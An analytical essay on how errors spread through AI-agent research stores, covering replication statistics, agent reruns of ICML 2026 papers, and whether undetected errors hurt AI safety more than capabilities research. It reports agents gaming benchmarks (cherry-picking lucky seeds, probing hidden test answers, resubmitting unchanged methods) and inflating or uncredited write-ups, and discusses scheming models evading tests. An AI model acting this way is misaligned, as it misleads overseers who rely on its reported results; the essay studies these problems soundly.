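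How much replication a finding needs depends heavily on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. If one in ten is true, and tests have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, most hypotheses with one successful replication are true. If only one in 1,000 is true, a hypothesis has a 1.6% chance of being true after one positive result, 20% after two in a row and 80% after three. When tests were also weaker and publication was selective, McElreath and Smaldino found that published positive results had to outnumber negative ones by at least five before most such hypotheses were true.

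Replicating more often had surprisingly little effect on how far researchers could trust a given tally. It mainly increased the number of hypotheses that reached a high tally. Targeting replications at promising but uncertain findings similarly helped more true hypotheses reach a high tally, without making any given tally more convincing. An agent should therefore judge a finding by its own replications, not by how much replication happens across the store.

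McElreath and Smaldino conclude that a low share of true hypotheses and a high false positive rate are the biggest threats to reliable research, with or without replication. They also found that careless original studies do more damage than low-powered replications. If one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, a hypothesis that succeeds in a careless original study (60% power and a 20% false positive rate) and one standard replication has about a 5% chance of being true. The chance is about 14% if the original study is standard and the replication has only 50% power.

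This comparison is slightly unfair to replication because the weak replications kept a 5% false positive rate and the careless originals did not. If the replications were as careless as those originals, and the originals met the usual standard, the chance would again be about 5%. Still, a good reason to improve the original studies first is that careless ones turn 200 of every 1,000 wrong ideas into positive findings instead of 50, leaving four times as many false findings to replicate.

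Improving original work can also take little effort for agents. *AI is writing more research code*, a World Bank blog post by Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), cites a benchmark of econometric tasks. Agents that could test and correct their programs got 97% of the results right, compared with 79% for agents that could not.

McElreath and Smaldino's model also suggests that failed replications are usually more informative than successful ones, and that leaving out null results on new hypotheses does little harm. Nissen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about null results, but the missing ones in their model include repeated tests of claims that already have some support. McElreath and Smaldino also suspect that their model understates the value of null results on new hypotheses, because it leaves out the effort people waste by unknowingly repeating each other's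 failures. There is no reason for a store to hide either kind of result, but it should show a failed replication next to the finding it tested.

### What happened when agents reran ICML papers

Two large projects in the summer of 2026 tested papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). People wrote most of these papers, but research agents read them too.

SAI, which Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago co-founded, examined all 168 papers chosen for talks, about 0.7% of submissions. Its system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 reruns. In 34 papers it reproduced more than 40% of the claims, and in only eight of those did it reproduce more than 80%. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers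 that had at least five checkable claims.

Many reruns failed because of missing files, incomplete instructions or broken software dependencies, and four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so these numbers don't mean that more than nine in ten of the papers were wrong. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, or 42% to 50% when SAI left out experiments that had not run, had stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. Some of the mismatches were serious, though. One paper's main selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

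SAI estimated that the median full rerun would cost about $8,900 at Google Cloud's list prices. Rerunning seventeen of the papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and one would cost nearly $2.2 million. With the error and detection rates from the earlier example, an $8,900 check would pay for itself only if more than 1,100 projects costing $100 each depended on the result. But projects that build on an expensive experiment are often expensive too.

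The other project, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), was an open challenge that invited people to have their coding agents try to reproduce an ICML paper of their choice and to publish a logbook of the attempt. An automated judge graded the logbooks. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible. In 23%, the judge marked at least one claim as falsified or contested. Missing materials and small-scale tests left many other claims unresolved.

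The agents found real mistakes, including a flawed theorem and a program that optimized a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory. Some authors confirmed the problems and began corrections. But review showed that other supposed falsifications were wrong, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

A reply to ProCreations, who came second in the challenge, reports a recount of the verdicts that found 405 claims the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. In one case, an agent tested a mathematical claim at the endpoint of its range and found that it failed there. Another agent tested mostly values well inside the range, dismissed a failure near the endpoint as slow convergence, and reported success. The judge graded each logbook on the evidence it contained, so both verdicts made sense. The endpoint test was the better experiment,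 so counting votes would have been a poor way to settle the conflict. A store should record which conditions each replication covered, as well as whether it succeeded.

Some reproduction attempts had almost no chance of catching a mistake. The logbook *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* describes giving a model ten problems to see whether it solved more of them with repeated tries than with a single try. This test replaced the paper's own method, so either result would have been very little evidence about the paper. In the selection rule, *d* would be close to zero for such a test, so even a very cheap one would be a waste of money.

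Another inexpensive check, recalculating a paper's claims from its own tables and figures, was much more useful. *Falsification logbook* did this for six claims in *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* and reported that all six were wrong. For example, the paper reported a 45% drop in performance, but the recalculated drop was 35%. The calculations took a few seconds and needed no new experiment. If a check like this costs $1 and catches 5% of mistakes, it saves more than it costs once more than two $100 projects depend on a finding, so a store could reasonably run it on every upload.

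### A successful rerun is not a replication

The World Bank post by Singh and colleagues also discusses an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. According to Torres (2026) in *No. 034*, 85% were computationally reproducible, but 26 contained substantive coding errors. Even if all of the about 17 articles that failed the reproducibility test had errors, at least nine articles with errors must have passed.

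Rerunning the same code on the same data repeats any bug and reproduces any false positive that arose by chance. In the example of 1,000 ideas, all 80 true positives and all 45 false ones would come out positive again. A finding with a 64% chance of being true would still have a 64% chance after a perfect rerun, compared with 97% after a successful independent replication.

Agents can also run checks that go further than a rerun but fall short of a replication. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to rerun the calculations in 4,452 economics articles and vary their assumptions. The system flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy need not change the conclusion. Varying the assumptions can expose a result that depends on one convenient choice,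 but it can't show whether the result would appear in new data.

Reading the code can catch bugs that a rerun repeats. The World Bank team has released instructions that lead an agent through more than 60 checks of a project's code without changing it. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare 100 machine-learning papers with their code. Of these, 87 had released code, but only eight had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. The agent reported 609 discrepancies. Machine-learning researchers judged a sample of 120 and considered only 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial.

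A store should therefore record reruns, code reviews and replications in separate fields. If it labeled them all "reproduced", an agent could easily treat a finding with a 64% chance of being true as if the chance were 97%.

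## Does error propagation slow AI safety research more than capabilities research?

To replicate a finding, researchers need to know what result would count against it. This is easy to determine for a claim that a new method trains a model 20% faster, because anyone can time the training. It is much harder for a claim that a model has no hidden goal, because a model that hides its goal well may pass the same tests as a model without one. Some researchers therefore expect wrong findings to do more damage in AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems under control and acting as people intend, than in capabilities research, which tries to make them more powerful.

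### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Capabilities research usually aims at something researchers can measure directly, such as a lower error rate or a faster program. A wrong finding therefore tends to fail when someone uses it.
2. Many safety claims have no comparable test. Researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens.
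3. Users are therefore less likely to notice a wrong safety finding, so it stays in use longer.
4. The longer it stays in use, the more later work comes to depend on it.

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they judge experiments and interpretations, and can settle many disputes with further experiments. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Capabilities research has plenty of scores to work with. Alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, includes all three kinds. Carlsmith worries most about the conceptual part, such as working out what could go wrong or building the overall case that a system is safe.

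Carlsmith also thinks safety mistakes can be harder to recover from. A capabilities mistake may ruin a training run, which the developer can repeat, but a mistake in the safety case for a dangerous model might leave no second chance. A reader commenting on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can ultimately check capabilities research against revenue, but can check alignment research only against human judgement, which may be faulty.

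*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, develops the argument in more detail. They assume that the agents are not attempting sabotage. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to start inventing the metrics that other agents optimize. A flaw in such a metric would affect every project that used it.

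Even correct findings can lead to a wrong conclusion if they rely on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose ten papers each test whether a new model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has only a 0.1% chance of passing all ten (0.5¹⁰). But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model will pass every test. The chance of passing all ten is then about 10%, a hundred times higher than if the tests were independent.

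### Experiments with automated safety researchers

Most of the experimental evidence comes from safety problems that someone has managed to turn into a score. Wen and colleagues gave their nine automated alignment researchers a problem of this sort. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. As a stand-in, the agents had to train a language model using labels from a much weaker one. Their score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

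(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the weak teacher gets 60% right and training on correct labels would give 80%, a student that gets 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference dataset, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

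The agents also found ways to raise their scores that taught nothing about supervision. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored highest by chance and used it to train the next one. They worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only with a very strict limit of around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

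Wen and colleagues then tried some of the agents' ideas in other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, but a second failed on programming. Another method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment, but when they tested it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, so this doesn't prove that the idea fails on large models. But an agent that read only the original result would probably have expected a much larger gain.

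*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of safety problems. Teams of five agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents tested each method on three to five benchmarks, and a method got a combined score of zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

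Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. A monitor also compared each method's description with its code before the method ran, which may partly explain the low rate.

These results are encouraging for safety work that has good benchmarks. But agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has noticed yet. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. That delay would occur even if every finding in the shared store were correct, so it is separate from error propagation.

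### Capabilities findings can be false too

False claims get into capabilities research even when results are scored. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval study, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the gain from a human-invented training method and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement, but both inflated their results with lucky reruns. Owen and Bye found that the write-ups also oversold the methods' novelty, describing in detail mechanisms that did little and barely acknowledging the existing work behind the methods. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human method in training, got the highest score by partly reimplementing it, but didn't mention it. An agent that relied on these write-ups would get a wrong idea of what works and what is new.

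The study is strong evidence that false results from capabilities agents aren't rare, and weaker evidence that they aren't easy to expose. Comparing scores after similar training times helped Owen and Bye see that Sol's gain was smaller than it first looked. But people did that work, and they had to check every result. The study didn't test whether another agent would have noticed the problem while using the method.

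The 2.4% cheating rate in the alignment experiments isn't comparable to the result of Epoch's study, in which both reports were inflated. Chen and colleagues counted individual attempts at short tasks, while Owen and Bye judged the final reports of two long projects.

Some capabilities research is also hard to score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents have mostly shown progress on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. No quick test can show which research direction will produce useful results in two years, in either safety or capabilities.

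### Some safety claims fail quickly

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental alignment research. Researchers can examine both a model's behaviour and its internals at computer speed, and their experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments.

For example, developers often train a model on responses written by another model, called the teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing responses that show bad behaviour often works surprisingly poorly at stopping the new model from learning it. Two of the behaviours studied were blackmail in an artificial scenario and confusion about the date. For both, dropping certain small sets of prompts from the training data did not remove the behaviour, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. A developer who wrongly trusted the filter could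 discover the mistake by testing the trained model.

Researchers can also create a clear test by planting a flaw. Carlsmith mentions a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues on whether auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models. Researchers who train a hidden objective into a model know whether an auditor has found it. But a technique that finds planted objectives might miss one that arose naturally, because the two could look different inside the model.

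The argument is therefore too broad as a comparison of two fields. It works better as a comparison between claims that have a direct test and claims that don't. The most important claims in safety research probably lack a direct test more often than those in capabilities research.

### A false optimizer claim and a false interpretability claim

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes how a new optimizer called Muon cut the record in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Suppose an agent then claims that its successor to Muon saves another 20%, bringing the time to about 20 minutes, but the agent compared it with a badly tuned version of Muon and it actually saves nothing. The next agent to try it would discover the error on the first run,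 because training would still take about 25 minutes.

A false claim of a 1% gain would take more work to expose. If training times vary with a standard deviation of 1%, comparing one run of each optimizer gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 200 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.1 points. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports scores based on 200 runs per solution in a similar contest for image recognition. Repeating a run that many times is practical when each run is short, but not when it takes weeks.

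The mistake could last much longer if the optimizer worked on small models but failed on large ones, because every small-scale test would support it. A company might discover the failure only after training a large model, and even then it would need a comparison run or a good forecast to recognize the result as disappointing. This could take months and cost a great deal, but the company would at least be measuring what it cared about.

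Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. One method from Wen and colleagues' agents searched the stronger model's internal activity for a "truth direction", a pattern meant to separate true answers from false ones. It used this pattern to decide which of the weak model's labels to trust, and recovered 0.93 of the gap. That score is evidence that the method as a whole worked on that data, but not that the pattern represents truth. In a dataset of chat preferences, the correct answer is the response people preferred, so the pattern could just as easily represent what people like.

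Suppose another agent nevertheless records that the pattern shows what a model believes, and later agents use it to build a lie detector. Agents that use the pattern only to select labels will keep getting good scores. The lie detector will probably pass a test on simple facts too, because people usually prefer true answers. An agent could expose the mistake in an afternoon by testing the detector on popular misconceptions, but only if it suspected that the pattern tracked popularity. If no agent did, a developer might eventually use the detector on a much stronger model, to judge statements that no person could check, and nothing would reveal the error if the detector labelled a lie as honest.

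Anyone who uses the optimizer to save time will see how long training takes, but someone who uses the lie detector won't see whether the model was lying and has to design a separate test for each way the detector might be wrong. This supports the argument, but both claims are hypothetical, and a different pair could support the opposite conclusion. A safety filter's failure can show up in a day of testing, while a false belief about how a new architecture will scale could go undetected for a year.

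### Longer survival and wider damage

If each user has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake, the mistake will last for two uses on average, or fifty if the chance is 2%. But a finding that few people need may never be used fifty times.

Suppose 20 later projects reuse a wrong capabilities finding and 10% of them inherit the error, while three projects reuse a wrong safety finding and half of them inherit it. On average, the capabilities error spoils two later projects and the safety error spoils 1.5, so the capabilities error spreads further even though its users are much better at catching it. It may also waste more money, if capabilities experiments use more computing power. There are no good figures for reuse or inheritance in either field, so the least certain part of the argument is the claim that more work comes to depend on errors that survive longer.

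Error propagation may also mislead safety research rather than slow it. When a capabilities method fails, someone sees a disappointing result and the schedule slips, but if a safety method fails unnoticed, agents keep publishing papers and their scores keep rising, so the field can appear to be moving quickly. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that an early handover of research to AI systems might seem fine and make people complacent. In the worst outcome, a developer would stop looking for errors because it believed it had solved the problem.

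Carlsmith argues that agents that cheat on tests or tell researchers what they want to hear also hold back capabilities research. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to fix these faults, and the fixes may carry over to safety research. However, they could arrive too late or depend on more powerful and therefore riskier systems.

### How to measure the difference

No published study appears to have compared how long wrong findings survive in AI safety and capabilities research, or how much work they waste. An experiment could make this comparison by planting errors. The pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has a useful design. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster.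 Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Researchers could instead give every team the same model and randomly choose which teams start with a false finding in their shared store. If the misled teams took ten hours to achieve what the others did in eight, the error would have added 25% to the time. Other teams could repeat the experiment with a safety task, such as identifying a planted goal, and an equally credible false finding. The researchers could also count how many later findings inherited the error and how many teams noticed it.

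This experiment would need safety tasks with known answers, which rules out the claims most central to the argument. It could therefore show little difference even if a large one existed. As substitutes, Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and research finished too recently for the agents to have seen the results. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of alignment papers while another team tries to find them. Running the same exercise on capabilities papers would give a direct comparison.

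A historical comparison would take less effort. Researchers could look up corrected papers in safety and capabilities research and measure how long each correction took. But the sample would include only mistakes that someone had found. If wrong safety findings are harder to notice, the longest-lived ones would be missing, and corrections could appear equally fast in both fields.
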